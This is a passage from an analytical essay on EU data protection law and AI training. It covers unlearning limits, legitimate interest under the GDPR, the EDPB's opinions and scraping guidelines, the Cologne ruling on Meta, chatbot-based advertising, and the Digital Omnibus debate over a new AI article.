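Researchers have tried to remove selected material from trained models without fully retraining them, with mixed results. Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that models retained an average of 21% of the material this "unlearning" was meant to remove, and 83% once their weights were compressed to four bits each, a common way of making models cheaper to run. Bourtoule and colleagues (2021) proposed preparing for deletion from the start by training separate models on separate parts of the data and combining their answers. If the data is split into 20 parts,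 removing Marta's data means retraining only one of the 20 models. But each model learns from less data, which makes the method unattractive for large language models.

A right that Marta can use before training is therefore worth much more to her than one she can use afterwards.

### When training can rest on legitimate interest

In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB accepted that a company may be able to train a model without consent if it meets the three conditions for legitimate interest. The board gave a conversational assistant and a fraud detector as examples of acceptable aims. The company must then consider whether it could use less personal data, or none. In weighing people's interests, it must consider whether the data was public, what relationship it has with the people, and whether they know their data is online. It can strengthen its case by letting people object before training without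 having to give a reason, or by leaving time between collecting the data and using it.

In its final guidelines, the EDPB adds that legitimate interest is not a last resort, but that companies should not default to it just because it seems less demanding. A company should carry out and document its assessment before it starts processing the data.

This is easier for a lab that uses public forum posts than for one that uses tracked browsing. Someone who posts a cycling tip has at least chosen to show it to strangers. Marta never published the list of pages she read, and she had even less reason than the poster to expect a lab to receive her data.

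#### If the data were collected unlawfully

The Irish authority also asked what happens to a model if the company trained it on personal data unlawfully. The EDPB distinguished three situations. Suppose the bidder relied on an invalid banner:

- If the bidder's model still contains personal data and the bidder goes on using it, the effect of the original breach depends on the circumstances. If the bidder relies on legitimate interest for the later use, the breach counts against it.
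- If a shop acquires that model, the shop should check whether the bidder developed it lawfully. How thoroughly depends on the risk, and a regulator's published decision against the bidder would be hard to overlook.
- If the bidder makes the model truly anonymous before using it, the GDPR does not apply to the model. The original breach then does not make later uses unlawful, even if the shop feeds new customers' personal data into the model, though the shop needs its own legal basis for that.

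The last of these seems to let companies take data unlawfully and keep what they learn from it, although the company that trained the model can still be fined. The EDPB noted that an authority may also order it to erase the unlawfully used data or, in some cases, the model. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission required the photo app Everalbum in 2021 to delete face recognition models built from users' pictures. It is less clear that an EU authority could order the deletion of an anonymous model, since the GDPR doesn't govern it. And when a case takes six years to decide, as Norway's against Xandr did, the model will probably have been replaced several times by then.

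### The Cologne decision and what followed

In April 2025 Meta announced that from 27 May it would train its AI on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts and on conversations with its chatbot. A consumer organisation from North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an injunction to stop Meta from using the posts. The court refused on 23 May.

The court provisionally found that Meta could rely on legitimate interest. It reasoned that training required large amounts of data that Meta could not reliably anonymise in full, and that no less intrusive method would have worked as well. In weighing the interests, it emphasised that the posts were public and that search engines could already find them. Meta had also removed direct identifiers such as names and email addresses from the training data, informed users, and let them keep their posts out by objecting or making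 them private. The judges accepted that the training set would include sensitive data and posts about third parties, but did not think this outweighed Meta's interest.

The court also saw no breach of the Digital Markets Act's ban on combining data across services without consent. Meta was putting posts from both networks into one training set but was not linking them to profile any user. The judges acknowledged that there was no case law on the point.

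The result seems at odds with *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, where the CJEU rejected legitimate interest for personalised adverts. But Meta used people's private browsing to decide how to treat each of them, whereas a language model uses public posts to learn how people write. Because of this difference, the Cologne decision does little to help the exchange and the bidder. The Cologne court's reasoning is also weaker for people without an account. If a friend's public post describes Marta's accident, she can't make that post private.

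The decision was preliminary, made in urgent proceedings, and no higher court has reviewed it. In August 2025 a court in Schleswig rejected a similar request from the Dutch foundation SOMI because the matter was not urgent, so it did not rule on the merits.

Regulators have mostly negotiated with companies instead of banning training. Meta postponed its training plans in June 2024 at the Irish authority's request. The authority let Meta proceed in May 2025, citing clearer notices, a simpler objection form and better filtering. It was tougher on the social network X, which had started training its chatbot Grok on Europeans' public posts before giving them a proper way to object. The authority went to the Irish High Court in August 2024, and X agreed to stop using posts it had collected between May and August. In April 2025 the authority opened a formal inquiry into Grok's training.

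### Data scraped from the web

Many language models learn from text that programs have copied from public websites, a practice called web scraping. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft adopted for consultation on 7 July, accept that private companies can rely on legitimate interest for scraping if they meet the usual three conditions.

The board expects companies to set precise collection criteria, leave out websites that typically contain certain kinds of personal data, and respect sites that clearly oppose scraping. After collection, a company could filter out patterns that look like phone numbers and replace some real data with artificial data. Measures against memorisation also count in its favour. The company might not have to inform each person if that would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, but it still has a general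 duty to be transparent.

The draft also covers a lab that obtains a dataset someone else has scraped. It does not cover an organisation's use of its own data, so it would not settle a dispute like the one in Cologne or cover a bidder's click logs. The board correctly adds that the GDPR still applies in the situations the draft leaves out, but the companies with the most behavioural data don't need to scrape.

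### Using chatbot conversations to choose adverts

A chatbot provider needs Marta's message to answer her question, but that doesn't give it a legal basis for training its next model on the message or using it to choose adverts, because those are different purposes.

In October 2025 Meta announced that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its chatbot, Meta AI, to choose the content and adverts they see. It left the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea out of the launch. EU law gives it good reasons to exclude the EU, because it would need consent for personalised adverts under *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, and the Digital Markets Act restricts combining data across its services. But chatbot conversations have played a part in advertising in the EU, as the Cologne ruling against Snap over its chatbot My AI shows.

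OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026, matching them to the subject of the conversation. As with contextual advertising, showing an advert for bicycle lamps beside a question about them requires no profile. But the advert is matched to what Marta has written, which may be about herself, rather than to a web page. If she asks why her knee hurts and sees an advert for a painkiller, the company has used information about her health to choose it. After *Lindenapotheke*, a company that did this in the EU would probably need her explicit consent, even if it deleted the conversation immediately afterwards.

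Memory makes this more serious, because an assistant that remembers past conversations can build a profile of the user without cookies. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, drafted guidelines on chatbot memory, AI agents and leaks of training data, and planned to adopt them in November 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Council of Europe drafts privacy rules for AI chatbots and agents*).

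### The proposed article on AI

In the Digital Omnibus, the Commission proposed a new Article 88c of the GDPR to confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Key GDPR Proposals* (2025) quotes the proposal as saying that such processing "may be pursued for legitimate interests" under Article 6(1)(f), "where appropriate". Companies would still need consent where other EU or national laws explicitly require it. They would also have to provide safeguards, including data minimisation, more transparency and an unconditional right to object.

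Member states changed their minds about the article repeatedly. Their draft of 15 April 2026 dropped it, as reported in Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. The draft of 21 May restored similar wording, as Tar and Newman (2026) report in *AI systems may rely on ‘legitimate interest,’ EU simplification package draft says*. In September the Irish presidency proposed a full article, now numbered 88bis, and the member states' position of 21 October includes it.

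#### The case for the article

The Council presents the Omnibus as a way to cut compliance costs and make Europe more competitive (White). For AI training, the argument is mainly about legal certainty. Without Article 88c, a company has to rely on an EDPB opinion that doesn't bind courts and a preliminary ruling from Cologne. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* warned that removing the Commission's wording could undo some of the legal clarity companies had worked hard to gain. Denmark told the other governments in June that it was hard to see any real simplification for AI without the article (Council of the EU).

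Thirteen organisations, mostly business groups from central and eastern Europe, argued on behalf of smaller companies in a September letter, IVSZ's *Getting the Digital Omnibus right* (2026). They wrote that start-ups face long, costly and uncertain assessments. They wanted an article on legitimate interest, not just a mention in a recital, and have since got one. They also wanted to remove the exception for laws that require consent, which they said could make the provision "inoperative in practice".

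Meta can afford lawyers to defend its assessment in Cologne, and a five-person company in Bucharest can't, so the letter raises a fair concern. But the article would save that company less work than the letter suggests, because the company would still have to show that it needs the data and that people's interests don't outweigh its own.

*Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy* (Kitson, 2026) reports a survey of 114 senior compliance professionals in Irish financial services, in which 64% opposed an EU proposal to let organisations develop and operate AI with personal data without first obtaining consent. The sample is small and from one industry, and the description of the proposal leaves out the balancing test.

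Some governments also objected. Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia argued that a special rule for AI breaks with the GDPR's principle of not regulating particular technologies, and Spain wanted to keep requiring companies to justify using real data (Ströbele Romero).

#### noyb's charge of "digital expropriation"

Two days after the Council's decision, noyb's *AI* (2026) called the text a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. The group says the text would automatically make it lawful to use personal data "in the context of AI", including chats and posts from decades ago, and that companies' profits would typically override people's rights.

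The first claim goes too far. Article 88bis refers to Article 6(1)(f), which includes the balancing test, so the test still applies, as Cornelißen notes. A company that fails it would still have no legal basis.

The European teachers' unions make a subtler version of the charge. ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), written about the September draft, warns that an article singling out AI could create a presumption that such processing is valuable, and so tilt the balance against students and staff. That could happen, since judges tend to assume that the legislature added an article for a reason. But recital 47 already accepts that direct marketing may be a legitimate interest, and Meta still failed to justify its adverts on that basis in 2023. This precedent is only partly reassuring, because an article carries more weight than a recital.

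The right to object also remains, but in a weaker form than the Commission proposed. The September draft did not mention it, and the presidency added a reference to Article 21 in October. Under Article 21(1), Marta has to give reasons relating to her particular situation, and the company can refuse if it has compelling grounds that override hers. She can object without giving a reason only when the data is used for direct marketing. The Commission would have given her an unconditional right to object to AI uses as well.

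According to noyb, the reference to Article 21 adds nothing because the right to object already applies, which is true of training based on legitimate interest. Cornelißen reads the text as extending the right to AI processing on any legal basis, which would be new for processing based on a contract. Either way, Marta can object only if she knows that a company has her data, and objecting after training raises the same difficulties as withdrawing consent.

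The ePrivacy rule would still govern collection from devices. None of the Council's six exemptions covers AI training, so the exchange would need consent to read u-48213 even if it wanted the clicks for a model. Once it had collected the clicks with valid consent, it could argue that training is a separate act and that Article 88bis now gives it its own legal basis. The EDPB's position on reusing such data and the principle of purpose limitation both weigh against that argument, but a court would have to decide whether the article changes anything.

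noyb's charge is most persuasive for data that companies already hold on their own servers. The ePrivacy rule doesn't protect a message that Marta typed into a social network in 2012, and she could not have expected anyone to train a language model on it. Purpose limitation and the balancing test are then her main protection, and both leave the first judgment to the company. The article also covers the "operation" of AI as well as its development. A bidder could claim that its ad-ranking model is an AI system and that targeting Marta is part of operating it. It should lose, because her interests outweigh its own for the same reasons as before, but it would have a new argument to try.

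noyb also writes that the Council approved the text with Germany's support. Germany voted against the overall position, as *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* reports. Its known objections concerned other parts of the package, so it may well have supported the article on AI.

#### Sensitive data left in training sets

Article 9 also prohibits processing sensitive data unless an exception applies, which is a serious obstacle for large training sets. A set of a billion posts will include some that mention an illness or a vote, and under *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* one sensitive item can bring a whole mixed dataset under the prohibition.

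The EDPB's draft on scraping suggests a way around this under current law. In *GC and Others* (2019), the CJEU held that the prohibition applies to a search engine only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities", so Google did not have to check every page before listing it. The EDPB thinks similar reasoning can cover sensitive data that a company scrapes incidentally, if the company takes measures against collecting and spreading such data. This has to be decided case by case, and the comparison is not close, because a search engine links to a page while a model may absorb the page's contents.

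The Omnibus would add an explicit exception, which the Council presidency limited to "incidental and residual" sensitive data (Council of the EU). A company would first have to try to avoid collecting such data, and would have to delete any it finds. If deletion is technically impossible or would take disproportionate effort, the company would have to keep the data out of the model's output and away from third parties.

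Industry groups object that a company must search for sensitive data to avoid it, which costs money and may not make anyone safer (IVSZ). They also complain that the exception doesn't cover what users type into a model, which a provider can't control. EDRi, by contrast, objects that sensitive data could lawfully stay inside AI systems. The Council's order of steps is a reasonable compromise for scraped text, where nobody wants the sensitive parts. It would not help the bidder with its "likely pregnant" label, because the bidder creates that label on purpose. The exchange could hardly call views of pages about chemotherapy residual either, because it could filter them out by web address.

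The two members of the European Parliament who share responsibility for the Omnibus disagree about how far it should go. The Social Democrat Marina Kaljurand has ruled out compromises on data protection, while Aura Salla, of the centre-right European People's Party, wants "a real deregulation agenda" and believes Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it lets them use data (Ströbele Romero).
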